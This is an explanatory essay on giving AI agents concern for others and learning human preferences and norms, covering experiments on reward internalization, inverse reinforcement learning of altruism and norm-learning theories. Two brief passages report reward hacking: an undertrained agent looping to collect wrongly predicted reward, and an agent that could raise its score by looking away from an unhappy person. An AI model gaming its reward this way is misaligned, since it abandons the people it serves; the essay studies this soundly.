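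However, coupling did not always save the Partner. In a corridor where the agent had to fetch food, a coupling of 0.25 was enough when the agents used energy slowly. When they used it faster, and food gave them different amounts of energy, the agent never helped at any coupling strength Sanyal tried, up to 1. He concludes only that observation has no effect in an agent when nothing connects what it observes to what it tries to achieve, and leaves open whether observation could be enough in richer systems.

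None of the simulated agents could look away, either. If the kitchen robot's score fell whenever Ana looked unhappy, the robot could keep its score up by helping her or by turning its camera to the wall. A designer who tied the score to Ana's facial expressions would have to make sure that helping her was easier than looking away.

### When the person giving the rewards leaves

Another way to give a machine a reason to help is to reward it for helping, as parents praise a child for sharing. But a learning agent tends to drop a behaviour once the rewards for it stop. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, proposed using the agent's rewards to train a second network to predict what the caregiver would reward. When the caregiver is away, the agent is rewarded according to these predictions instead.

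They first tested the idea on an agent moving around a small grid. Each step forward carried a small penalty, and a simulated caregiver rewarded the agent for reaching a green square. After 6,000 rounds, the caregiver left. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square, as expected, since moving was still penalized and the reward was gone. The agent with the second network kept going to the square and did as well as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

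Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compared an agent that stopped learning once it behaved well with one that kept learning from its predicted rewards. They trained the agents on grids with one obstacle and tested them on grids with five. The agent that had stopped learning coped with some of the new grids, but the one that kept learning did significantly better, and nearly as well as an agent that still received real rewards. The second network therefore seems most useful when the agent faces situations that its caregiver never saw.

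In a prosocial version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when another agent reached its own goal. A boulder blocked that agent's way, and the learner could help by moving it. After the caregiver left, the learner with the second network kept clearing the path in new grids, while the one without it stopped.

The method can fail if the caregiver leaves too early. When the second network had a twelfth of the usual training data, the agent earned more and more predicted reward while reaching the goal less often. In one example, it moved in loops that the network wrongly scored as valuable.

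Even a well-trained network learns what the caregiver rewarded, which may differ from what the other agent wants. Suppose Ben praises the robot every time Ana gets her tea. The robot could learn that giving Ana tea is good and keep bringing it after she has switched to coffee. To learn that it should bring her whatever she wants, it would need to see Ben's praise change when her preferences do. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner similarly note that if the caregiver had rewarded the agent for moving the boulder, it would have learned that moving boulders was the goal.

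They compare their method to language model training, in which developers collect people's ratings of outputs and train a reward model to predict them. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) later found that simulated learners whose values an expert had shaped kept performing steadily after the expert was gone. But learners that had their own model of the environment, and whose choices the expert had only biased, kept improving and eventually overtook them. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) trained reward models on records of caregivers responding to children, then used those reward models to train small language models in grammar rather than values.

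### Should machines copy human kindness?

Some researchers hope to find the mechanisms that make people care about each other and build them into machines. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024), for example, proposes training a machine in stages modelled on how the brain develops, beginning with movement and prediction.

Supporters of this approach argue that people are the best working example we have of intelligent agents that care about others. Toddlers help others long before they get much moral education, which suggests that the basic mechanism is fairly simple. More intelligent people also don't seem noticeably less kind, so concern for others might survive an increase in intelligence.

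Critics reply that differences in intelligence between people are tiny compared with the gap between people and a far more capable machine. They also doubt that giving a machine a toddler's helpfulness would achieve much. We trust adults with hard decisions partly because they have spent decades being cared for, judged and argued with. Supporters can answer that this experience refines a helpfulness present from the start, and that a machine would need the same starting point to benefit from it.

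The good and bad parts of human nature may also be hard to separate. Someone who loves their neighbour may therefore hate anyone who hurts that neighbour. People can notice such faults in themselves and try to correct them. Perhaps a machine could copy that ability too, but it is probably among the hardest parts of human nature to copy.

The most serious objection may be that people treat each other well partly because they live among rough equals. Suppose Ben is tempted to finish Ana's coffee beans, which he values at 5 and she values at 10. If he gives her losses 0.3 times the weight of his own, her loss counts as 3 to him, so he comes out 2 ahead and takes the beans. But if Ana would then stop sharing her biscuits, which he values at 3, he comes out 1 behind and leaves the beans alone. Someone who gave her losses a weight of 0.6 would leave them alone in either case. As long as Ana can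 respond this way, the two people look equally considerate. A machine that gave her losses the same weight as Ben does, but needed nothing from Ana, would take the beans.

How people treat farm animals, which cannot retaliate, suggests that human concern often weakens when power is very unequal. But some rulers have been kind when they had little to fear, so fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why people care about others.

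The objection is weaker against a machine that places a fixed weight on others. The Partner in the food-sharing experiment could take no actions, so it could neither reward nor punish the Possessor, yet the coupled Possessor fed it. But a fixed weight also left the agents in the prisoner's dilemma open to exploitation. If designers let the weight fall when others take advantage, as people's concern often does, they would need to make sure that it did not also fall when others had nothing to offer. They could test this by training agents with very unequal power and checking whether the strong ones keep helping the weak.

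## Inferring from behaviour how much people care about others

In most of these experiments, a designer chose how much weight an agent gave to others. People already give each other some weight, and a robot that knew how much could better predict what they would do, such as whether Ben would rather wait for his coffee than see Ana go without tea. A designer might also want the robot to be about as generous as the people it works with. In both cases the robot has to infer the weight from people's behaviour, because few people could state it as a number.

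### Being ahead and being behind

The formula *b* + *w* × *a* gives Ana the same weight however much Ben has. But people often care more about someone who has less than they do. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model that allows for this. If Ben gets *x* and Ana gets *y*, the outcome is worth this much to Ben:

- *x* − *α* × (*y* − *x*) when Ana has more,
- *x* − *β* × (*x* − *y*) when Ben has more,
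- *x* when they have the same.

*α* measures how much Ben dislikes being behind, and *β* how much he dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that *α* is at least as large as *β*, so nobody dislikes being ahead more than being behind. They also assumed that *β* is at least 0 and less than 1, because someone with a *β* above 1 would throw away their own points to reduce their lead.

Suppose Ben can choose between 5 points each, or 8 for himself and 2 for Ana. The equal split is worth 5 to him and the unequal one is worth 8 − 6*β*, so if he picks the equal split, his *β* must be above 0.5. Suppose he then chooses 9 for himself and 4 for Ana over 5 each. The unequal split is now worth 9 − 5*β* to him, so his *β* must be below 0.8.

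The robot can't learn anything about *α* from these choices, because Ben was never behind. It would need to see him make a choice that could leave him behind, such as 4 points each or 5 for himself and 9 for Ana. If he picks 4 each, his *α* is above 0.25, and he has given up a point to stop Ana from getting five more, which no positive *w* could explain.

When Ben has more than Ana, the two formulas agree, with *w* equal to *β* ÷ (1 − *β*), so a *β* of 0.5 corresponds to a *w* of 1. A robot that had only seen Ben share when he had more might conclude that he always values Ana's gains at least as highly as his own. That conclusion would be wrong once Ana had more than him.

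### One choice is weak evidence

Ben might also have picked the equal split because he misread the options. To allow for mistakes, researchers usually assume that people choose the better option more often, but not always. A common formula for the probability that Ben picks the equal split is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*k* × *d*)),

where *e* is about 2.718, *d* is how much more the equal split is worth to him, and *k* is how reliably he picks what he prefers. At a *k* of zero he might as well toss a coin, and at a very high *k* he almost never errs.

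Suppose the robot thinks Ben's *β* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and *k* is 1. When Ben chooses between 5 each and 8 for himself and 2 for the other person, *d* is 6*β* − 3, so he picks the equal split 23% of the time if his *β* is 0.3 and 77% of the time if it is 0.7. If he picks the equal split once, the probability that his *β* is 0.7 rises from 50% to 77%, and if he picks it again, to 92%. If he then takes the 8, the probability falls back to 77%. If *k* were only 0.25, the first choice would have raised it to 57%. A robot that assumes people choose more carefully than they do will therefore become too confident about how kind they are.

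Some of what looks like error may be a change of mind. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) studies public goods games, in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. Suppose there are four players, and each point in the pot pays every player 0.4 points. Someone who contributes a point loses 0.6 overall, while the other three gain 1.2 between them, so a player should contribute if their *w* towards each of the others is above 0.5. In real games, people typically contribute a fair amount at first and then less and less. Economists still disagree about how much of this giving comes from concern for others and how much from confusion about the rules.

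Earlier attempts to sort players into types often left a large group that fitted none of them, which researchers labelled "confused" or "others". Hausladen and colleagues used 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people to group players by how their contributions rose and fell over time. They then fitted a model in which a player can switch between intending to cooperate and intending to defect. About 21% of players switched often. If the model is right, no single weight describes these people, and a partner should be patient with them, because they often return to cooperating after a brief defection. But a confused player trying things out might produce much the same record.

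### Measuring generosity as an angle

Psychologists use a related measure called social value orientation, which describes how a person weighs their own outcomes against someone else's. They usually estimate it by asking people to choose between several ways of dividing money with a stranger. They often express it as an angle *θ*, where the person values an outcome at

cos *θ* × own gain + sin *θ* × the other's gain.

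At 0° the person cares only about themselves, at 45° they care about themselves and the other person equally, and at 90° they care only about the other person. The weight *w* is the tangent of the angle, so the *w* of one half at which Ben would hand over the last cup corresponds to about 27°. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) cites a similar scale that Jack Sawyer proposed in 1966.

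In 2019 Wilko Schwarting and colleagues used this angle to predict how drivers would behave when merging into traffic or turning left in front of oncoming cars. Their program estimated each driver's angle from how the car had moved so far, then predicted the next few moments by assuming that each driver was responding as well as possible to the others. On recordings of real traffic, using the angle reduced errors in the predicted paths by 25%.

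An angle can improve predictions without measuring how much a driver cares about others. A driver who leaves a gap for a merging car may be considerate, or may just be tired and slow to close it. The difference hardly matters for an automated car deciding whether to merge, but it matters more to a designer who wants to build a machine as considerate as people are.

### Working backwards to a reward function

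Choosing between two splits takes one decision, but most help in a kitchen takes many steps. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, can handle such sequences. One common version works like this:

1. The researchers describe each situation by a few features, such as whether Ana has a cup and whether Ben has one.
2. The program makes a first guess at the reward function, which converts those features into a reward.
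3. It trains a simulated agent to earn as much as possible under this guess.
4. It compares how often the agent ends up in each situation with how often people did.
5. It raises the reward for situations that people reached more often than the agent did, lowers it for those they reached less often, and goes back to step 3.

Suppose Ana has a cup 60% of the time in recordings of the kitchen, but only 20% of the time when the simulated agent takes Ben's place. The program's guess at what Ben cares about then puts too little value on Ana having a cup, so the program raises that value. It stops adjusting the guess once the agent behaves much as Ben did.

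An agent with a reward function can plan a new route if someone moves the dishwasher to the opposite wall, because it has learned which results are worth having. Copying Ben's movements would be simpler, but a program that has only learned which way he turns at each spot is of little use once the dishwasher has moved. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued in 2000 that a reward function is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior". Learning a reward function only works if the features include whatever matters. If they leave out whether a cup is clean, the agent may bring Ana dirty ones.

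A more basic difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For instance, a function that assigns zero to every situation fits anything Ben does, because it makes all his choices equally good. Programs therefore need another rule for choosing among the functions that fit.

The method also assumes that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. If Ana is new and opens three wrong cupboards before she finds the tea, a program might infer that she likes opening cupboards. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about someone who is still learning. They prove that some methods work under particular assumptions about how the person improves, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

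### Learning generosity from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a machine could learn how generous a group is by observing its members. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino participants to help others more.

The participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs make onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen. A chef puts three onions in a pot, fills a bowl and delivers it for 10 points. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other chef had to walk much further for theirs. The participant could leave an onion for the other chef on a shared counter, but this used up time in a 60-second round. The other chef was a program, though the participants didn't know this.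 It signalled for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

In the first round, Latino participants passed an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants passed 0.14. A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but it was less than half the standard deviation within either group.

In the second round, the participants moved to the harder side. Half of them had a partner that passed them onions, and the rest had one that never did. When they returned to the easier side for the third round, those who had received help passed about twice as many onions per soup as they had in the first round. The number hardly changed for the others. A minute of help therefore changed how generous people were, so it is hard to treat their first-round generosity as a fixed trait.

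Oliveira and colleagues trained the agents only on data from the first round. They cut the play into 2,958 short recordings, each running from when a participant picked up an onion to when they put it down. In 476 of these, the onion ended up on the shared counter. They trained one agent on each group's recordings and two more for comparison, one only on recordings in which people shared the onion and one only on recordings in which people kept it.

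For each agent, they then compared the average reward for the steps of sharing an onion with the average for the steps of cooking with it. The agent trained on Latino participants valued sharing more highly than the one trained on White participants, and both valued it more than one comparison agent and less than the other.

Because the features had plain meanings, the researchers could also see how much each agent valued them. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot counts as 1, the other chef having an onion counted as 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino participants and 0.08 for the one trained on White participants. These numbers work much like *w*, but they don't directly measure how much more one group cares than the other. The first is more than three times the second, while the groups' actual sharing differed by a factor of less than two.

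Oliveira and colleagues also tested the two agents in six rearranged kitchens without further training. The agent trained on Latino participants put a higher relative value on sharing in all six.

### From onions to money

A harder test was whether this generosity would carry over to a different task. In the "keep or donate" problem, one agent starts with 5 units of money and another starts with 2. Each spends 1 or 2 units on expenses at every step. The first agent earns roughly enough to break even, while the second earns far too little. At each of 100 steps, the first agent either keeps its money or donates one unit. The agent with values learned from Latino participants donated more often than the one with values learned from White participants.

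The researchers did much of this transfer by hand. They decided that the other chef having an onion corresponded to the other agent having money, and that onions in one's own pot corresponded to having money oneself. They kept the learned values of 0.27 and 0.08, added a penalty for running out of money, and let each agent learn the new task by trial and error. An agent that receives over three times as much reward whenever the other has money would be expected to donate more. The test still shows that an inferred reward can guide behaviour in a task with quite different actions, once someone has matched the features.

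The experiment doesn't show that people would act as their agents did, because no participants played the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues suggest having people play it in future. They also cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. So people's generosity in one setting may be a poor guide to their generosity in another.

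The study also covered only two groups and one kind of help. The researchers paid participants the same 2 dollars whatever they scored, so participants who helped lost points but no money. They might have helped less if their pay had depended on how many soups they delivered.

Another problem is that about 48% of the Latino participants were men, compared with 22% of the White participants. Men shared more than women, and this difference was about twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. Oliveira and colleagues report that the cultural difference remained when they took gender into account. But the agents learned from each group's play without this adjustment, so some of the apparent cultural difference between the agents may be a difference between men and women.

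Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's account of the research that a company could tune a system to a culture's values before using it there. But people within each group vary so much that a machine that treated everyone as typical would often be wrong. A group's average might still be a reasonable first guess about a stranger, as long as the machine revised it after seeing what that person did.

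### Kindness or enjoyment?

Some participants may have passed onions because they wanted the other chef to do well. Others may have enjoyed using the counter or wanted the calls for help to stop. A program that sees onions reaching the other chef can conclude that people value this, but not why.

Suppose Ben sometimes washes a mug for Ana, which is worth 4 points to her. Let *m* be what he gets from the washing itself, after subtracting the effort, and *w* the weight he gives to Ana's gains. Washing the mug is then worth *m* + 4*w* to him. If he does it on 88% of mornings, this total is 2 by the earlier formula with a *k* of 1. Ben may enjoy washing mugs and not care about Ana at all (*m* = 2, *w* = 0). He may be indifferent to washing and care about her somewhat (*m* = 0, *w* = 0.5). Or he may hate washing and count her gains as his own (*m* = −2, *w* = 1). Watching him make the same choice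 for another year wouldn't show which of these is true.

The robot could find out by watching Ben with someone else. Suppose their colleague Carla doesn't much mind a dirty mug, so a clean one is worth only 1 point to her. Washing it is then worth *m* + *w* to Ben. If he simply enjoys washing, he will wash Carla's mug on 88% of mornings too. If he is indifferent to washing and has a *w* of 0.5, he will wash it on 62% of mornings. If he hates washing and has a *w* of 1, he will wash it on only 27%.

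Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. In their model, each agent has a level of altruism *λ*, which works like *w* but applies to the average of the others' rewards. An observer who watches only one group can't be certain of people's own rewards, even if it already knows every *λ*. But if it sees each agent in two groups, and the other members behave differently enough, it can work out every *λ* exactly, as well as each agent's own rewards, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. The robot needs to see everyone in two groups, not just Ben, because it doesn't know beforehand what a clean mug is worth to Ana or Carla. One extra person can be enough, because Ana, Ben and Carla can form three pairs, with each person in two of them.

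The proof assumes people know what the others want, and that each person gives everybody the same weight. The second assumption seems doubtful for a real office. Suppose Ben doesn't mind washing mugs, and gives Ana a weight of 0.5 and Carla none. He washes Ana's mug on 88% of mornings and Carla's on 50%. A robot that assumed equal weights would infer that he dislikes washing mugs (*m* = −0.67) but does it because he cares about everyone (*w* = 0.67).

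Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their methods on simulated agents, whose true altruism they knew. Their best method first estimates which strategies the agents are probably following, then searches for rewards under which those strategies would be nearly the best available. They tried it on three-player games with randomly generated rules, drawing the players from a pool of four agents. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, its average error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with the same amount of play from one group. A slower method of theirs had an error of 0.059 with a single group, so one group can sometimes be enough for a fairly accurate estimate, but that method was less reliable in games with four players.

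They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly spiteful chefs, who had different preferences and worked in pairs. They used recordings of the chefs to build an artificial partner whose altruism they could set to any level. When the recordings covered all three pairs, a chef working with this partner did almost exactly as well as with one given the chef's true preferences, even though the recordings contained no kind behaviour.

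With an older method that learned from only one pair, making the partner more altruistic didn't help the chef, and sometimes made things worse. If a machine mistakes a person's spite for their tastes, it may do more harm the more it tries to please them. The comparison with the newer method is a little unfair, because the older one could not combine recordings from several pairs. But the newer method also did much worse with only one pair.

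### Several kinds of people instead of one average

Even an accurate average can fail to describe anyone in the group. Suppose six of the ten people in an office have a *w* of 1 and four have a *w* of 0, so the average is 0.6. A person with a *w* of 0.6 would hand over the last clean cup if it were worth 2 to them and 4 to a colleague. A robot that used the average would expect all ten to do so, and would be wrong about four of them.

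Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, proposed learning several sets of weights for a society instead of one. They assume that people broadly agree on what each value means, for example on which of two trains is more comfortable, but disagree about how much each value matters. Their program sorts people into groups and learns one set of weights for each group. It repeatedly moves each person to the group whose weights best match their choices, then adjusts each group's weights to fit its members. It is also designed to keep the groups distinct, to avoid creating a separate group for every person.

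They tested this on 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who had each made nine choices between two routes. The values were saving time, saving money and comfort. A single set of weights, with nearly all the weight on comfort, matched 80.7% of people's choices on average. With three groups, each with its own weights, the figure rose to 84.5%. The largest group, about 262 people, still cared mainly about comfort, but about 88 people cared mostly about time and about 38 mostly about cost.

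The gain of about four percentage points is modest, but the groups also fitted people's reasons for travelling, which the program had no information about. People on business trips were more than twice as common in the group that cared about time as among travellers overall, and people on shopping trips were nearly twice as common in the group that cared about cost. A separate program that was free to ignore the three values matched over 96% of choices, far more than any of these weights did, but its predictions could not be explained in terms of time, money or comfort.

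Two later papers extend this work to behaviour that takes many steps. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) give each value its own reward function and infer how heavily each agent weighs each value. They tried this in simulations of firefighting and of choosing routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) sort agents into groups and learn a way of behaving for each group. They have the agents compare pairs of behaviours, because demonstrations mainly show what someone considers best. A reward function learned from demonstrations alone may be poor at ranking the options that people avoid.

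The Swiss travellers were choosing only for themselves, so we can't infer altruism from their weights. But the same method could treat a person's own gain and other people's gain as the values, and sort people by how they weigh the two. In the office of ten, the robot would start out 60% sure that a newcomer was one of the generous people. If the newcomer handed over the last cup, the robot would become 92% sure, using the earlier formula with a *k* of 1. It still couldn't tell whether the newcomer cared about the colleague or had only done what newcomers are expected to do.

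## Why learning preferences does not by itself teach norms

A newcomer who gives a colleague the last cup because people expect it of newcomers is following a norm. On most days, nobody could tell her from someone who does it because she cares about the colleague. The two would behave differently when the expectations changed. On her last day, for instance, someone who had only been complying might keep the cup.

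### Following a rule on two conditions

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Bicchieri argues that people prefer to follow a norm provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it too. She adds that they may also expect punishment if they don't. People can hold these beliefs without liking the norm. She contrasts such norms with moral rules, which people keep whatever others do. For example, Ben would not poison the coffee even if all his colleagues did.

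Suppose an office of ten people has a rule against eating lunch before noon. Everyone is hungry by half past eleven and would gain 2 points by eating then. Nobody minds when anyone else eats. Yet they all wait until noon, and when a visitor unwraps a sandwich at twenty to twelve, they all frown. Each thinks the others care about the rule and frowns to avoid standing out.

If the robot asked everyone in private and added up their answers, early lunch would come out 20 points ahead. The robot might then lay the table for half past eleven, and nobody would come. Suppose each frown takes away 0.5 points from the person who receives it. If Ana expects all nine colleagues to frown, she would lose 4.5 points and gain 2 by eating early, so she waits. She would eat early only if she expected three frowns or fewer.

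The same ten people could just as easily have no such rule. If nobody expected frowns, they would all eat at half past eleven and nobody would frown, so their expectations would be correct. They would give the robot the same answers about their own tastes with or without the rule, so no method of adding up those answers would let the robot work out whether the office had the rule.

A robot that watched people instead of asking them would make a different mistake. If it saw ten people eat at noon every day, it might infer that they like eating at noon. It would then expect Ana to wait until noon on a Saturday, when she has the kitchen to herself and eats as soon as she is hungry.

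### Choosing not to know

People who seem generous may also be complying with an expectation. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reported experiments with a dictator game, in which one person decides what a stranger gets. In the basic version, people chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for the stranger, or $5 each. Of 19 people, 14 (74%) chose $5 each.

In another version, people again chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but they didn't know what the stranger would get. The stranger's amounts were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, taking the $6 would also give the stranger $5. Anyone could find out by clicking a button, at no cost. Of 32 people, 14 (44%) did not click. For 16 of the 32, the amounts were the same as in the basic version, and only 6 of those 16 (38%) chose the option that gave them and the stranger $5 each.

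Concern for the stranger's money can't easily explain this. Someone who values each dollar the stranger gets at *w* dollars of their own prefers the equal split in the basic version if 5 + 5*w* is more than 6 + *w*, which means *w* is above 0.25. In the other version, taking the $6 without looking is worth 6 + 3*w* on average. Clicking and then choosing the better option is worth 5.5 + 5*w* on average, which is higher whenever *w* is above 0.25. Everyone who cared enough to share in the basic version should therefore have clicked in the other version.

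The groups were small, but *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result with a double-blind version designed to rule out other explanations. Many people seem to care more about not knowingly taking the selfish option than about the stranger having the money. The experiments don't show whether they were thinking of other people's disapproval or of their own self-image.

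Ben might always leave enough milk for Ana's tea when the carton is transparent, but never shake an opaque one to check how much is left. A robot that had only seen him use transparent cartons would overestimate how much he cares about her tea.

### Paying people to guess the norm

In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber described a way to measure the norm itself. They asked people to rate each possible choice in a dictator game on a four-point scale, from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. People earned money if their rating matched the most common one. Someone who saw nothing wrong with keeping all the money would therefore do best to ignore that opinion and give the rating they expected from others.

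Krupka and Weber compared two versions of a two-player game. In one, the first player had $10, the second had nothing, and the first could give away any amount. In the other, each had $5, and the first player could give up to $5 or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same final amounts, but people judged ending up with all $10 more harshly when it meant taking the other player's money. Other participants, who played the game, shared more equally in the version that allowed taking. Players who cared only about the final amounts would have behaved the same way in both.

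Krupka and Weber explained the difference by assuming that people weigh money against how appropriate an action is. The same assumption also accounted for results from earlier experiments, and the weights people gave to money and appropriateness were fairly similar across experiments.

The robot's designers could use the same method in the office. In an ordinary survey, all ten people would say that they don't mind early lunches. If the designers paid them to match each other's answers, they would probably all say that eating early is inappropriate. Although they would be wrong about what their colleagues privately think, they would correctly predict that those colleagues will frown at someone who eats early.

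### Context, strength and agreement

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a 2019 analysis of how people represent norms, counts queueing for coffee as a norm because people demand it of each other, but does not count adding milk as one.

Norms depend heavily on context. When researchers asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the answers were specific to the scene. Preferences vary with the situation too, but norms also depend on who is present and in what role. People in an office might excuse a visiting client who eats at half past eleven but disapprove of a trainee who does the same.

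Norms also differ in strength. People largely agree on how to rank phrases from "suggested" to "required", or from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". The analysis proposes a scale on which 0 means forbidden, 0.5 optional and 1 required. Eating early might be at 0.3 and eating a colleague's lunch at 0.02. The robot could not infer these numbers directly from how many people comply, because a group may still demand something that many of its members have stopped doing.

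A learner must also estimate how widely people share a norm. In early results from the same research, 94% of people named the most common norm for a scene, but only 21% named the eighth most common. If only Ben believes that teaspoons belong on the left of the drawer, the robot has learned something about Ben rather than a shared norm. It would need evidence from other people before correcting them.

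### Rules with no apparent point

Suppose the people in an office hang the kitchen mugs with the handles to the left and criticize anyone who doesn't. This is an arbitrary norm, one that a group enforces although its content has no material effect on anyone's welfare. A robot could know what everyone in the office likes to eat and drink and still have no reason to suspect that this norm exists.

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call such norms "silly rules", though they stress that the people who keep them may take them very seriously. Their main example is the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, which they keep warm in smoke and fit only with dark feathers. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used 9, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun.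 A machine that inferred the purpose of the arrows might skip the smoking and use whatever feathers it had. But the other men mock one man who makes his arrows with bright feathers and much longer shafts.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model of why groups might keep such rules. In each encounter, one member of a group is a possible victim and another is a bystander. An outsider keeps the rule if the bystander punishes violations, and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider keeps it and loses 1 when the outsider breaks it. If the rule is arbitrary, the victim gains and loses nothing either way. Punishers lose a little in every encounter to show that they are ready to punish. Members can leave at any time, after which they gain and lose nothing, so if the punishers' loss is negligible, staying is better than leaving when more than half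 of the group are punishers. Members don't know the proportion of punishers, but they learn about it from each encounter.

Arbitrary rules add encounters without reducing the number that involve important rules, and they let members find out, with little at stake, whether people still punish. Suppose a member thinks that 60% of the group are punishers, but gives this belief only as much weight as two past encounters, 1.2 with a punisher and 0.8 without. If the next bystander is not a punisher, her estimate falls to 1.2 ÷ 3, or 40%, and she may leave the group. If she has first had nine encounters over arbitrary rules, six of them with punishers, the same bystander lowers her estimate only to 7.2 ÷ 12, or 60%.

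The researchers simulated groups of 100 members, of whom 60 were punishers. When members were already confident of this, arbitrary rules only left them worse off, and groups with many such rules were more likely to shrink or collapse. When members had become less confident, the rules helped, provided that members lost little by showing they were ready to punish. About 75% of the groups in which 90% of encounters involved arbitrary rules survived 250 rounds, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer arbitrary rules lost most of their members even when they survived. In another test, only 40% of members were punishers, so members did worse by staying than by leaving. Groups with many arbitrary rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and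 error.

The model shows how arbitrary norms could help a group, but not that real groups keep them for this reason. It also fits the mugs better than it fits the lunch rule, which leaves everyone 2 points a day worse off. People misjudging what their colleagues think seems a better explanation for the lunch rule.

A robot that moved to another office could reasonably expect a norm against stealing lunches there, because groups have good reason to want one, but it should not expect the mugs to face left. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine that ignores this difference would misjudge which norms are likely to vary between places. Arbitrary norms are therefore a useful test of whether a machine can learn what a particular group enforces, and *Reading the Room* (2026) uses them to test language models.

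### What should a machine aim to follow?

Some researchers conclude that individual preferences are the wrong target for a machine. In her talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) criticised the usual practice of training models on people's stated preferences. She argued that groups coordinate on shared judgments of what is acceptable, and that these judgments shape what each member thinks. They come partly from courts and legislatures, but also from ordinary conversations, such as one about whether a coworker should have left the milk out. These processes have their own rules and can settle unclear cases, which adding up preferences can't do.

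Hadfield would not give a machine a fixed list of norms either, because norms change and differ between groups. She wants machines to have normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction what a group enforces and to adjust their conduct to it. She points out that people can do this in communities new to them. A machine that kept updating its estimates of people's preferences would avoid part of her criticism, since it too could adapt. But if it asked only about private tastes, it would not learn the group's norms and would still lay the table too early.

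*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives other reasons against relying on individual preferences. People's preferences change, sometimes because of addictive or oppressive surroundings. They can also conflict from one context to another or be unacceptable to everyone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still let machines learn a reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can readily trade quality against cost. For broader tasks, they want machines to follow standards that suit the machines' social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

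Suppose Ana asks the robot for Carla's yoghurt. A robot that aimed to satisfy Ana would hand it over. One that added up everyone's preferences might do so whenever Ana wanted the yoghurt more than Carla did. One that followed a sensible standard for helpers in a shared kitchen would refuse, however hungry Ana was.

However, the standards people would agree on may differ from the norms they enforce. A robot that followed the office's current norms would hold lunch until noon. If the ten colleagues negotiated a standard for the robot, they might find that none of them wants the rule. A designer who stops targeting individual preferences must still choose between enforced norms and negotiated standards, and any negotiation will depend partly on what people want.

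### Where preferences come from

A more radical view is that preferences are largely a product of social life. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue that people mostly act by working out what someone like them would do in the circumstances. Their theory is meant to explain how people behave, not to serve as a plan for building machines. On their account, the brain completes patterns it has learned from its culture, much as a language model continues a text, and needs no built-in reward to maximise.

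In one example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. She will probably eat the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana this time. If she remembers that apples are forbidden, that will affect what she does whenever she comes across one. Her brain has also inferred her liking for apples from her past and her surroundings, so it could change with them.

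The theory accounts for several features of norms, such as their arbitrary content and how people often follow them without thinking. Leibo and colleagues accept that theories based on maximising rewards can explain many of the same facts, but they consider their own simpler because it doesn't require anyone to specify people's preferences in advance. This is debatable, because their theory assumes a lot by starting with a network that has already absorbed a culture, and such a network could probably be made to fit almost any behaviour.

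They also define norms more narrowly than most of the researchers above. They count behaviour as normative only if a conventional pattern of sanctions supports it among a large group of people who are mostly strangers, so the lunch rule of a ten-person office might not qualify. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* argues instead that a norm could exist in a community that has never needed sanctions.

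### Are norms just preferences about other people?

A defender of preferences can reply that people have preferences about each other's conduct as well as about lunch. Ben doesn't want anyone to smoke near the food, and he frowns at people who do. If the robot learned these preferences too, it might not need a separate notion of norms. The idea that Krupka and Weber used fits easily into the formula from earlier. A person could choose the action with the highest value of

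own gain + *w* × the other's gain + *g* × appropriateness,

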